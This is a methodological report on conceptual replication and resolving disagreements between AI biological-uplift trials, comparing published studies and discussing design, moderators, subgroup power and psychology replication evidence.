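A direct replication reuses the original tasks, so it can't show whether they were a fair choice. Checking that requires a conceptual replication, in which another team chooses new tasks. This is hard to organise because the second team must know exactly what the claim is but as little as possible about how the first team tested it.

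### Briefing the second team

The two teams first have to agree on the question. "Does AI help novices with biology?" is too loose, because either a quiz or two months of laboratory work could count as a test of it. Chan and colleagues want future studies to measure five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. The teams should specify which of these their claim covers, as well as the people, the AI models and the comparison. One possible claim is that access to mid-2025 chatbots, compared with the internet alone, adds at least ten percentage points to the share of adults without laboratory training who can complete multi-step laboratory work on their own.

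The teams also decide in advance how they will interpret their results. A confidence interval entirely below ten points would count against this claim, one entirely above ten would support it, and one that includes ten would leave the question open. Both teams should report a result in these terms even if they prefer another endpoint. Otherwise one may publish success rates and the other average marks, which nobody will be able to compare.

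A coordinator outside both teams then gives the second team the claim but withholds the first team's tasks, instructions, pass marks and results. This is difficult if the first trial has been published, because anyone qualified to design a wet-lab uplift trial has probably read about Active Site's. A funder could avoid the problem by commissioning both teams at the same time, before either has results. For a trial that is already published, the coordinator could recruit people who run teaching laboratories and haven't followed the debate about AI.

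The second team chooses its own tasks, participants, time limit and scoring. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends five properties for the task, in order of importance. It should be safe. It should be "resolving", meaning that few or no people can complete it without AI. It should represent something a real threat would involve. It should have stages that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and its scoring should depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. Independent stages would have helped in the Active Site trial, where only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production.

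The advice to choose tasks that can reveal a difference between the arms is riskier. A task that nearly everyone completes without AI leaves no room for improvement, but tasks can also be too hard, as in Active Site's trial, where almost nobody in either arm finished all three core ones. The same paper suggests that organisers could limit the time, leave out some supplies or mislabel samples to create a barrier that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. A team that picks obstacles for this reason will probably find more uplift than one that picks ordinary tasks, so it should explain how it chose them. A small pilot with only the internet arm would show whether a task is far too easy or too hard, without tempting the team to keep the tasks on which AI did best.

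Once both designs are final, the teams exchange them, and each writes down the results it expects from both studies. If the first team gives an 80% chance that the second trial will show a gain of at least ten points, it can't easily call the task unsuitable when no gain appears. The predictions can also reveal a bad design before anyone spends money on it. If the second team believes that AI helps novices but expects its own trial to show no gain because the task is too short, it should change the task.

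The predictions don't have to be accurate to be useful. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected far more uplift than Active Site found, and their numerical predictions made clear how surprising the result was.

### How independence gets lost

Few people have run an uplift trial, and they tend to help one another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* thanks four SecureBio researchers for help with study design and operations. Three of them also co-wrote Zhang's study, and one of those three sat on the committee that decided which participants counted as full attenders. Scale AI, where several of Zhang's co-authors work, also contributed to Active Site's operations, as did a co-author of RAND's 2024 study of attack planning. The first author of OpenAI's 2024 trial gave technical help to the Los Alamos pilot, and OpenAI supplied the model for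 it.

None of this is improper, and the advice probably made each study better. But if a shared adviser misunderstands how novices use chatbots, that mistake can enter both designs, and the two results may agree because of it.

Funders overlap as well. Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum funded Active Site's trial. Sentinel Bio and the forum each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Active Site consulted its funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over the design. Sentinel Bio also helped fund *BioTIER* (2026), a set of prompts for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests. Several AI firms also funded *BioTIER*, and RAND helped develop its list of risks. *BioTIER* states that the funders had no role in its content or analysis.

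A funder can still influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for. If the same few organisations all worry about novices making viruses, several independent teams may study that while nobody studies experts in the laboratory.

Two studies can also share test questions. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection AI reports four tests of biological knowledge, all of which also appear in Zhang's study. If one of the answer keys contains a mistake, the same correct answers will be marked wrong in both studies.

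Scoring software can cause the same trouble. Zhang and Reflection AI both used a program called Inspect to test AI models on multiple-choice questions. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the program treat a clear answer as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring, but other evaluators who use the program and don't notice the problem will underrate the same models. In Zhang's study, such an error could affect only the scores of models working alone, not the comparison between novices with and without AI.

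A shared rubric is more dangerous because it can affect the measured uplift. In Zhang's study, people with AI wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. If two teams use a rubric that rewards length, both may find uplift even if the extra words add nothing. Two teams that use the same AI model as a grader take a similar risk.

Even a moderate chance that a new design shares a flaw with the original can remove about half of its advantage over an exact rerun. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a successful exact rerun raised the probability that AI helps from 60% to 74%. A successful new design raised it to 96%, assuming the second team had avoided any flaw in the first protocol. If there is instead a 50% chance that the second team inherited the flaw, perhaps because both teams took their grading rules from the same adviser, the probability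 rises only to about 84%. This figure assumes that an unsuitable task would hide a false advantage for AI as well as a real one.

Each team should publish a list of its advisers, funders, task writers, graders, rubrics and software so readers can look for overlaps. How much an overlap matters depends on the suspected error. If critics think the first team graded too leniently, using the same rubric again defeats the purpose of the second study, while a shared funder is a minor concern.

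### The existing trials as unplanned replications

Nobody briefed the existing teams in this way, but they asked roughly the same question and designed their own studies, which are a kind of unplanned conceptual replication.

The earliest of the larger studies tested models that are long out of date. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), 36 people with varying expertise planned imaginary attacks, using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one model scored slightly lower and those made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. Some participants also struggled to get past the models' refusals.

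OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The Los Alamos pilot in 2025 tested the question through laboratory work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could try twice, and experts briefly helped people who got stuck.

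| Result in the Los Alamos pilot | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group is ahead by only two people in the first row and one in each of the others. With one success in the internet group, even four successes out of five in the AI group would not have been statistically significant. The help from experts also makes the results after a second attempt hard to interpret, since it may have replaced some of what AI would otherwise have contributed. The paper's text mentions only one additional success in the internet group at the second attempt, but its results table shows two, which matches the final count of three in the text.

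Zhang's study found much more uplift, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. "4.16 times as accurate" slightly exaggerates this because 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones).

The study had 57 participants, but ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight test sets. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, which usefully compares people with themselves. But this isn't random assignment, and the overall result depends heavily on how those ten people happened to work. The organisers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task.

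Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight test sets. On a test of virology troubleshooting, those with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%. Experts scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The exception was a virology design exercise that took up to 13 hours. People averaged 53% with AI and 58% without it, which is no clear difference. Zhang attributes this to everyone receiving the most important research paper at the start, so AI couldn't help by finding it. That is plausible, but only about 15 people attempted the exercise, and the organisers accidentally left part of one question out of the instructions, so they dropped three of the ten grading criteria for that part. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because on a five-hour coding task with participants from the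 same programming group, people averaged 78% with AI and 17% without it.

AI companies also run planning trials with experts and publish the results in model reports, often called system cards. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates or similar training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Their plans averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that AI improved experts' scores on a different planning task by a factor of 1.97.

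According to Zhang's paper, a planning trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But the company chooses the task, the graders and which details to publish, so two positive results from the same company are less independent than two from separate institutions.

### What differs between each pair

A reader could conclude from these studies that AI helps with written work but not with laboratory work, or that newer models help and older ones didn't. Both explanations fit most of the results because the studies differ in many ways at once.

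| Pair | Results | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024 | Neither found a significant gain | Participants, models, refusals, task, scoring |
| OpenAI, 2024, and Anthropic, 2026 | Small gain, large gain | About two years of model development, task, scoring, mix of expertise |
| Los Alamos and Active Site | Small lead for AI, no clear difference | Number of people, days or weeks, expert help, task, models |
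| Zhang and Active Site | Large gain, no clear difference | Written or physical work, hours or weeks, scoring, experience with AI, method of assignment |
| Zhang and Anthropic, 2026 | Both found a large gain | Novices or experts, questions or plans, models, scoring |

The conflict between Zhang and Active Site has attracted the most attention. Newer models can't account for most of the gap, because both studies took place around the middle of 2025 and offered several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Physical work is the obvious explanation, but the participants' preparation also differed. Some of Zhang's participants had experience with testing language models or writing prompts, while Active Site gave its participants four hours of training. These differences could produce the conflict even if both studies were free of errors.

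The two laboratory studies don't clearly conflict. The Los Alamos pilot is so small that its results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. If somebody repeated it with 500 people and found the same proportions, there would be a real disagreement to explain. The AI model would be an unlikely explanation, because Active Site's participants had newer ones. The simpler task and the help from experts would be more likely explanations.

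Agreement can mislead in the same way. RAND and OpenAI both found no significant gain, which may have been because the models of the time were weak, or because both trials, despite their different designs, were too small to detect a moderate effect. Zhang and Anthropic agree that AI helps, but both measured what people wrote. If AI is better at producing correct-looking documents than at enabling people to act on them, both studies will overstate the practical benefit, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

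Chan and colleagues are therefore right to advise against comparing uplift estimates directly. The estimates aren't even in the same units. Putting an odds ratio of 4.16, a rise of 0.88 points out of ten and a lead of one person out of five on a common scale requires assumptions about the tasks.

### When many teams design their own tests

A pair of studies can't show how much results normally vary when competent people test the same idea in their own way. Two social science projects measured this variation by asking many teams to test the same idea at once.

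Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, had 15 research teams independently design studies of five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. One question was whether a negotiator who opens with an extreme offer loses the other side's trust. The organisers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people to the resulting studies. For four of the five questions, different teams' designs produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the question with the narrowest spread, the estimates ranged from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations.

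Because the organisers assigned people to designs at random, differences between participants can't explain why results varied between designs. The teams' skill also accounted for practically none of the variation. Combining all the designs was still useful, and gave overall support for two of the five ideas but not the other three. Other scientists who saw the materials could partly predict each design's results, which is another reason to collect predictions before a conceptual replication.

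The teams in that project worked on five questions with fairly short online studies. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) studied one question, whether competition makes people behave less morally. Research teams submitted 95 designs. The organisers picked 45 at random and assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 per design.

Across the 45 studies, competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by just under a tenth of a standard deviation. But the true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times the average standard error (the typical error from having a limited number of participants). The result of any one study therefore depended more on its particular design than its confidence interval suggested. If the true effects follow a bell curve, these figures imply that competition improves behaviour in roughly three designs out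 of ten.

Nobody has run a project like this on AI uplift. Results could vary less between designs, because whether cells survived is less open to interpretation than whether a person behaved morally. They could also vary more, because uplift trials range from multiple-choice questions to months of laboratory work, while Huber's and Landy's teams all designed online studies. Zhang's results on eight test sets suggest considerable variation, since the same study found a more than fourfold gain on one coding task and none on the long virology exercise.

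### What this means for a single uplift trial

The confidence interval of a single trial accounts for chance variation in who took part and which arm they joined, but not in which task the organisers chose. An uplift trial can therefore be free of errors and still be a poor guide to the general question.

Suppose that, across all reasonable designs for testing novices in a laboratory, AI raises the success rate by ten percentage points on average, but the true gain varies between designs with a standard deviation of ten points. AI would then lower the success rate in about one design in six. Suppose also that a funder can afford 600 participants and that about 30% of people succeed.

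| Study | Typical error in the estimate of average uplift |
|---|---|
| One design with 600 people | 11 points |
| One design with 6,000 people | 10 points |
| Six designs with 100 people each | 5.5 points |

The published margin of error for the single trial with 600 people would be about 7 points either way. That is right for the trial's own task, but the margin for the general claim should be about 21 points. Recruiting ten times as many people would hardly reduce the larger margin, because most of that error comes from the choice of design.

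The made-up figures make the six small trials look somewhat better than they are, since six teams cost more to set up than one and each small trial provides little evidence by itself. But the figures still show why a reader should treat the Active Site result as strong evidence about its own tasks and weaker evidence about laboratory work in general. The same applies to a trial that finds a large gain. Zhang was right to use eight test sets for this reason, although one team chose them all and a second team might have picked eight others.

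A single team can also build some of this variety into its own trial by writing 20 tasks that all fit the claim and drawing a few at random for each participant. The result would depend less on any one task, but all 20 would still reflect the same team's idea of what laboratory work involves. An outside team is more likely to include tasks the first team would not have thought of.

### A different result may answer a different question

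The main weakness of conceptual replication is that a second team with a different result may have tested a different claim. If the first team reports that AI doesn't help novices finish two months of laboratory work, and the second reports that AI helps them finish a three-day exercise, both can be right, so the second result doesn't reveal an error in the first.

This problem is especially common with uplift because people use the word to mean different things. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which novices planned with either Beam or Kimi K3, another model whose weights anyone can download. That comparison helps a company judge whether releasing its model would add to the risk from models already available, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps novices beyond what the internet offers. If Beam and Kimi K3 gave novices the same large advantage over the internet alone, the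 trial would find no difference between them, and a careless reader might count it as a failure to replicate Zhang.

Agreeing on the claim beforehand prevents the most obvious mismatches, but any written claim leaves room for interpretation. "Multi-step laboratory work", for example, could mean three steps or thirty. If the coordinator removes the ambiguity by specifying the task, the time limit and the pass mark, the study becomes a direct replication. The coordinator should probably make the claim just specific enough that both teams would accept, before seeing any data, that a negative result in either study counts against it.

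The disagreement may also be about which risk matters. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes an arrangement that neither Zhang nor Active Site tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI, and then trained staff or an automated commercial laboratory carry it out. A team that studied this arrangement might find a large uplift, because participants would need no manual skill. That result would matter to a risk assessor, but it would give no reason to think that Active Site had miscounted, graded badly or chosen the wrong people.

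## When two studies disagree

Two uplift trials can give different results by chance, because one contains a mistake, because they tested different claims, or because AI really did help more under the conditions of one trial. Researchers should consider these explanations in that order. Chance comes first because checking it takes only arithmetic on the published numbers. Mistakes come next because interpreting a wrong number wastes time. Differences in conditions, or moderators, come last because confirming one usually takes a new experiment, and researchers can always propose another.

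### Chance

People often say that two studies conflict when one result was significant and the other wasn't. They should compare the two estimates instead. In the invented trial, 20 of 50 people finished with AI and 10 of 50 without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Suppose a rerun of the same size finds 13 of 50 against 10 of 50, an uplift of 6 points. The standard error is 8.9 points for the first estimate and 8.4 for the second. For the gap between them, it is

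√(8.9² + 8.4²) ≈ 12 points

The two trials' estimates of uplift differ by 14 points, slightly more than one standard error. If the true uplift were the same in both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the difference does not need an explanation yet.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap in uplift between the two trials runs from −10 to 38 points. It includes zero, but the true uplift could still be very different in the two trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 14 points, each trial would need about 300 people per arm.

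Chance is a less likely explanation for the best-known conflict in this field. Zhang's written study found an odds ratio of 4.16, while the ratio for Active Site's endpoint was about 0.8. By a rough calculation, a gap that wide would appear only about 2% of the time if both had measured the same thing, which is reason enough to look for other explanations.

### Errors in either study

Researchers tend to look harder for mistakes in the study whose result they dislike, so the two teams should agree on a list of checks and apply it to both studies. For every mistake they find, they should calculate how much correcting it would change the gap between the two results. Recoding materials in the Active Site trial, for example, changed the explanation for people's failures but not the number who succeeded, so it can't account for the conflict with Zhang.

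### Different questions

In one study that the Many Labs project repeated, British students who imagined meeting a British Muslim later reported less prejudice. The effect was 0.86 standard deviations in the original and 0.13 in the rerun. Crisp, Miles and Husnu (2014) pointed out in a reply that the project hadn't asked participants about their religion. Some may have imagined meeting a member of their own group, which isn't what the original study tested. Turkish participants imagined meeting Christians, although Kurds or Armenians might have been a better choice of outgroup.

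Crisp and his colleagues also argued that the average effect across earlier studies of religious groups was only 0.22, close to the rerun's result. If 0.22 is about right, most of the conflict comes from the original estimate being too high, which makes their first argument less necessary.

When two uplift trials disagree, a good way to check whether they measured different things is to calculate the same endpoint for both. One trial might count only finished work while the other also counts partial progress. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm was behind on the endpoint but ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, so two teams could have reported opposite results from the same participants. If the gap disappears with a shared endpoint, no further explanation is needed.

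### Calling every failure a hidden moderator

If the studies still disagree after these checks, it is reasonable to suspect a moderator. But a moderator is also a convenient excuse for a failed rerun, and critics have blamed such failures on the lighting or the experimenter's beard.

*Are we truly special and unique?* describes a failed attempt, with Spanish participants, to replicate an American experiment on how thoughts of death affect people. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards may care less than Americans about being unique and having free will, care less about distancing themselves from animals, or fear death less. The researchers thought all three explanations unlikely but couldn't rule any of them out.

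Another of the Many Labs reruns tested whether seeing an American flag makes people favour Republican positions, and found no effect. The original authors, Ferguson, Carter and Hassin (2014), accepted this result but listed several differences between the experiments. Theirs took place in 2009, soon after Barack Obama became president, and the rerun was four years later. Some participants in the rerun were online, and many had just done other tasks that mentioned the United States. They concluded that the rerun was really a conceptual replication. They had proposed some moderators that the project included, which is better than thinking of them afterwards. But they also said that they hadn't expected a difference between online and laboratory participants, and that the data did little to confirm or disconfirm their current theory.

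Some hidden conditions are real. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune there. Anyone who proposes a moderator for an uplift trial should also make a testable prediction. If they think daily chatbot use explains why AI helped in one trial and not the other, they should predict how much more AI will help daily users than other participants in a new trial, and say what result would change their mind.

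Researchers who attribute the disagreement to a moderator should accept that it narrows the original claim. If AI helps only novices who use chatbots daily, then "AI helps novices" was too broad, even if the first trial's numbers were correct.

### The experimenters' regress

Arguments about moderators often turn into arguments about competence. The sociologist Harry Collins studied one such argument in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To decide whether their detectors were good enough, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. According to Earp and Trafimow, he concluded that physicists are more likely to settle such disputes by negotiating who counts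 as a competent experimenter than by examining the experiments objectively.

The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, and the details of the case partly support him. Critics found a mistake in one of Weber's computer programs. Weber also reported simultaneous signals from his detector and one in another city, but because of a time zone error, the recordings were more than four hours apart. Critics could identify both mistakes without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Physicists also tested their detectors by feeding in artificial pulses of known strength. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, so the tests didn't fully settle the dispute, but they made the argument less circular.

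An uplift trial can run into the same circular reasoning. If novices with AI fail, a critic may say that they used it badly and cite the failure as evidence, though nobody would question their skill if they succeeded. The organisers can avoid this by testing the trial on a case where they already know the answer, such as a small third arm in which a human expert coaches novices. If coached novices do no better than the internet arm, the task was probably too hard, or the time too short, for the trial to detect help from any source. If coaching makes a clear difference and AI doesn't, critics will find it harder to blame the trial.

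### How much hidden conditions have mattered in psychology

Van Bavel and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, looked for evidence of hidden moderators in the 100 studies of the Reproducibility Project. Raters who didn't know the replication results scored each topic for how much its findings were likely to depend on time, culture, location or population. Studies with higher scores replicated less often (r = −0.23).

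Yoel Inbar replied in the same year that the association might be spurious. Social psychology topics had higher scores than cognitive psychology topics, and only about 25% of the social studies replicated, compared with 50% of the cognitive ones. Within each field, the link between the scores and replication almost disappeared. Van Bavel and colleagues answered that sensitivity to context may be one reason the two fields differ. Social psychology could also have done worse for other reasons, such as smaller effects, and a correlation across 100 studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

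Experiments that deliberately vary the conditions are more informative. Many Labs 2 repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries, and 15 of the findings replicated. According to *Kinds of Replication*, whether an effect appeared depended little on the laboratory or the sample, though effect sizes varied somewhat, particularly among the larger effects. *Kinds of Replication* also cites an analysis of 68 effects from preregistered projects in which many laboratories ran the same procedure. For most of these effects, the variation between laboratories was small or zero.

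These results count against the explanation that a finding failed to replicate because the rerun was in the wrong country. They are less informative about how much real effects vary, because an effect that doesn't exist anywhere has little room to vary.

Many Labs 5 (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested whether expert advice could make failed replications succeed. It repeated ten studies from the Reproducibility Project whose original researchers had raised concerns about the rerun's design before it began. Only one of the ten reruns had produced a significant effect. The project revised the protocols, had experts review them, and ran both the old and revised versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding. The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37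 in the original studies. However, the project covered only ten studies, and the reviewers could only fix problems they knew about.

*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* gives more weight to hidden conditions. It acknowledges that researchers often invoke them only after a replication fails and that direct evidence for them is limited. But the team's own preregistered replications found that small changes in method can matter. In one, minor changes to the materials, such as how varied the examples were, altered the strength of an effect on how people categorise things. The paper adds that researchers often adapt their materials to the people they study, which a standard protocol used everywhere can't do.

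Both positions fit the results of Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), who separate three sources of variation in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*.

| Source of variation | What differs between studies | Evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who takes part, with the same design | 70 replication studies across several laboratories | Fairly small |
| Design | How researchers test the same idea | 11 sets of studies with different designs | Large |
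| Analysis | How researchers analyse the same data | 5 projects with many analysts | Large |

Holzmeister and colleagues warn that their estimates are very uncertain, especially for design and analysis, where they had few projects to draw on. Still, their results suggest that when two psychology studies disagree, the cause is more likely to be how the researchers set up the test than whom they recruited.

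### Why these figures may not carry over

Most of these psychology studies were short, and participants in different laboratories saw the same materials. In an eight-week laboratory trial, local differences in equipment and staff have far more opportunity to affect the results. Agee, Fourtassi and Monfils (2025), in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences*, list laboratory environment and testing methods among the possible reasons for failed replications. They cite Crabbe and colleagues, who tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories and tried to keep everything identical, but still got different results on some of the behavioural tests.

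*The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* argues that findings repeat more easily in the physical sciences because the causes there are often strong and act the same way everywhere, while complex systems vary and change. An uplift trial involves both kinds of cause. A chemical reaction with fixed ingredients should behave similarly in Boston and Berlin, but a novice's eight weeks of conversations with a chatbot may go differently in each city.

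The treatment also changes. Psychologists can show people the same story or flag ten years later, but an AI model may be retired within a year, and its replacement can be much better at the task. The finding that population matters little also comes from studies that had nothing to do with skill. In an uplift trial, recruits with too little skill will fail with or without AI, and very capable ones may not need it. Psychology's figures are therefore a reason to suspect the design first, but they are a poor guide to how much results will vary between uplift trials.

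### Subgroup tests

The cheapest way to test a moderator is to look for it in data from a finished trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports four such tests, none of which found a moderator. All four were for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

| Possible moderator | p |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 |
| Experience with biology | 0.27 |
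| Experience with AI | 0.12 |
| Number of YouTube searches | 0.38 |

These tests check whether the effect of AI differs between participants, for instance whether it is larger for people with more biology experience. The odds ratios linking reasoning ability to success were almost the same in the internet arm (1.95) and the AI arm (1.84), and the direct test for a difference gives p = 0.90. A reader who compared only the p-values for each arm could wrongly conclude that AI makes reasoning less important, because reasoning ability significantly predicted success in the internet arm (p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (p = 0.075).

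The trial was also much too small to rule out moderators. The AI arm's lead in cell culture was 14 points, with a standard error of about 8. If the team splits the participants into two equal groups, the difference in uplift between the groups has a standard error twice as large, about 16. For an 80% chance of detecting a moderator, the uplift in the two groups would have to differ by about 44 points. AI would have to raise the success rate by 36 points in one group and lower it by 8 in the other. Detecting a more plausible difference of 14 points would take nearly 1,500 participants.

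Even a clear subgroup result wouldn't show that the characteristic caused the difference. People who already use AI a lot may also be younger, richer or more interested in technology. A stronger test is to assign the suspected cause at random. If the organisers suspect that novices don't know how to question a model, they can give a randomly chosen half of each arm a week of extra training in using AI and see whether it increases the uplift. This needs just as many people as a subgroup analysis, but the result is easier to interpret.

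### Comparing old and new models without participants

Researchers can test one suspected moderator, the generation of the model, without recruiting participants. Rodriguez and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 models on the step of the cloning task where participants chose their materials. They report that the 2026 models avoided several consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The 2025 models also performed much worse with badly written prompts. This second finding may matter more for uplift, because novices often don't know what information to give a model or what to ask.

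A comparison like this should also run the old models again. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so even the same model will get some of the prompts it once failed right the next time. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 mistakes AI models had made in medical conversations and reproduced only 3,390 of them. The share reproduced ranged from 2.9% for lifestyle advice to 74.1% for patient safety and triage. If a team had tested only a new model on all 7,010, it could have mistaken some of this inconsistency for progress. But when the researchers tested 12 models on mistakes they had reproduced, they also found real progress, with some newer versions, such as GPT-5.2, passing where GPT-5.1 had failed.

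Newer models don't fix every problem. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) gave two 2026 models from different companies the prompts that had produced AI-written diary entries about a real person's life in 2025, then checked entries for the same 60 days against records of what had happened. Both models failed on all 60 days, much as the 2025 originals had. The prompts contained little about what the person had done each day, so even a perfect model couldn't have written an accurate entry. A novice who leaves out essential information about an experiment might get equally little benefit from a better model.

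This study also shows how marking can go wrong in a comparison of models. The raters were not supposed to know which model had written each entry. When this blinding failed, the researchers discarded the ratings and had the entries rated again.

The biggest limitation of comparing models without participants is that better answers don't necessarily lead to more uplift. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models alone scored 55% to 61% on the virology test where Zhang's novices with AI scored 28%. Saved conversations are also hard to replay beyond the first message, because the participant's second message responded to the old model's answer. Such a comparison can show that newer models give better advice, but measuring how much of that advice novices can use requires a trial.

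### Building a bridge between two studies

When two studies differ in many ways at once, researchers can connect them with a series of studies that each change one feature. For example, a wet-lab study might find no clear uplift while an in silico study finds a lot. The series below starts from the Active Site trial and ends with written work that experts mark. Every study has an internet arm so that researchers can see where the uplift changes. A harmless exercise is enough for all of them.

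| Feature changed | Study to add | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (the Active Site trial) | |
| Model | A wet-lab trial with current models | Kind of participants, task, scoring |
| Participants | A wet-lab trial with laboratory novices who use AI every day | Current models, task, scoring |
| Task | An in silico study in which such people write plans and trained staff carry them out | Current models, kind of participants, scoring by instruments |
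| Scoring | New marking of the same plans by experts, who pass those they expect to work | Current models, participants, plans |

If the uplift rises sharply when the model changes, better models are the likely explanation. If it stays small until the task is reduced to writing plans, the difficulty was probably in carrying them out.

The check in the last row needs no new participants. Suppose each arm writes 100 plans. Trained staff succeed with 30 of the AI arm's plans and 20 of the internet arm's, an uplift of 10 points. Experts who read the same plans pass 60 from the AI arm and 30 from the internet arm, an uplift of 30 points. Two-thirds of the uplift in the experts' scores would then come from how they scored the plans, perhaps because AI writes plans that look better than they are. The experts must not know which arm wrote each plan or whether the staff succeeded with it.

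Apart from the feature being changed, neighbouring studies should be as similar as possible. To change the task, the organisers can recruit one group of people and randomly assign them to do the laboratory work or only write plans. They can't randomly assign years of experience with AI, so when comparing people with different amounts of it, they should recruit from the same places and ask about education and laboratory experience. Giving a random half of the novices extra AI training would be a better-controlled test, although a week of training can't replace years of use.

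The order in which the model and the participants are changed can affect the answer. Current models might help only people who already know how to use them. If so, the wet-lab trial that changes the model first would show no improvement, and the one that then changes the participants would show a large improvement, even though both changes are needed. To detect this, a team needs to test all four combinations of old or new models and inexperienced or experienced users, which is possible only while the old models are available.

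A complete bridge would be expensive because it includes two more wet-lab trials, each of which would need about 300 people per arm to reliably detect a 14-point change. An organiser who is already planning a wet-lab trial can get part of the answer for much less by asking every participant to write a plan before starting the laboratory work. Experts can mark the plans, and the team can then compare the uplift in the plans with the uplift in the laboratory for the same people, models and task.

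## Choosing which check to run, and in what order

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Funders won't pay for both a rerun and a new design every time somebody doubts a result, so they have to decide which error is most likely and choose the check that would catch it.

### Which check catches which error

In the table below, "exposes" means that a check can identify the error, and "hints at" means that it may give a puzzling result without revealing the cause.

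| Kind of error | Reanalysis | Direct replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Exposes: a second team can compare the code and categories with the records | Hints at: a one-off slip won't recur, but a reused script or grading rule repeats its mistake | Hints at: new code and grading may change the result without showing why |
| Design flaw | Hints at: the records may contain signs of it, such as chatbot use in the internet arm | Misses: the rerun has the same flaw | Exposes: a design without the flaw gives a different result |
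| Hidden moderator | Hints at: subgroups may differ, if anyone recorded the condition | Hints at: the result may change with new people or a new place | Hints at: the result may change, but so have many other things |
| Analyst choice | Exposes: other analysts can try other methods on the same data | Misses: the second team follows the original analysis plan | Hints at: the new team makes its own choices, but on different data |

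The table omits chance because chance isn't a mistake. Reanalysis can show how wide the margin of error is, but only a trial with new participants can show whether a result was a fluke.

The table's entry for design flaws and conceptual replication is its most optimistic. It depends on the second team not having inherited the flaw, and on both teams having agreed beforehand that their designs test the same claim. No check in the table exposes a hidden moderator, because that requires an experiment that deliberately varies the suspected condition.

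Passing one check is also little reason to expect a trial to pass another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates three questions: whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers, whether other reasonable analyses of those data give similar results, and whether new data do. It cites research in the social and behavioural sciences that found almost no correlation between the answers. In that research, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. Effects in replications were typically less than half the original size. Nobody knows whether uplift trials follow the same pattern.

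### An invented example with two null results

If two trials in a row find no uplift, how much the second result should reassure a risk assessor depends on whether the second trial repeated the first or used a new design. The inputs below are invented, except for the 36% power, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports for an odds ratio of 2.

Before any trial, the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI gives real uplift. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the trial's design masks it, perhaps because the tasks are too hard for anyone. A trial with a sound design has 90% power, so it misses real uplift 10% of the time. If the design masks the uplift, or the AI gives none, the trial finds a significant advantage 5% of the time by chance.

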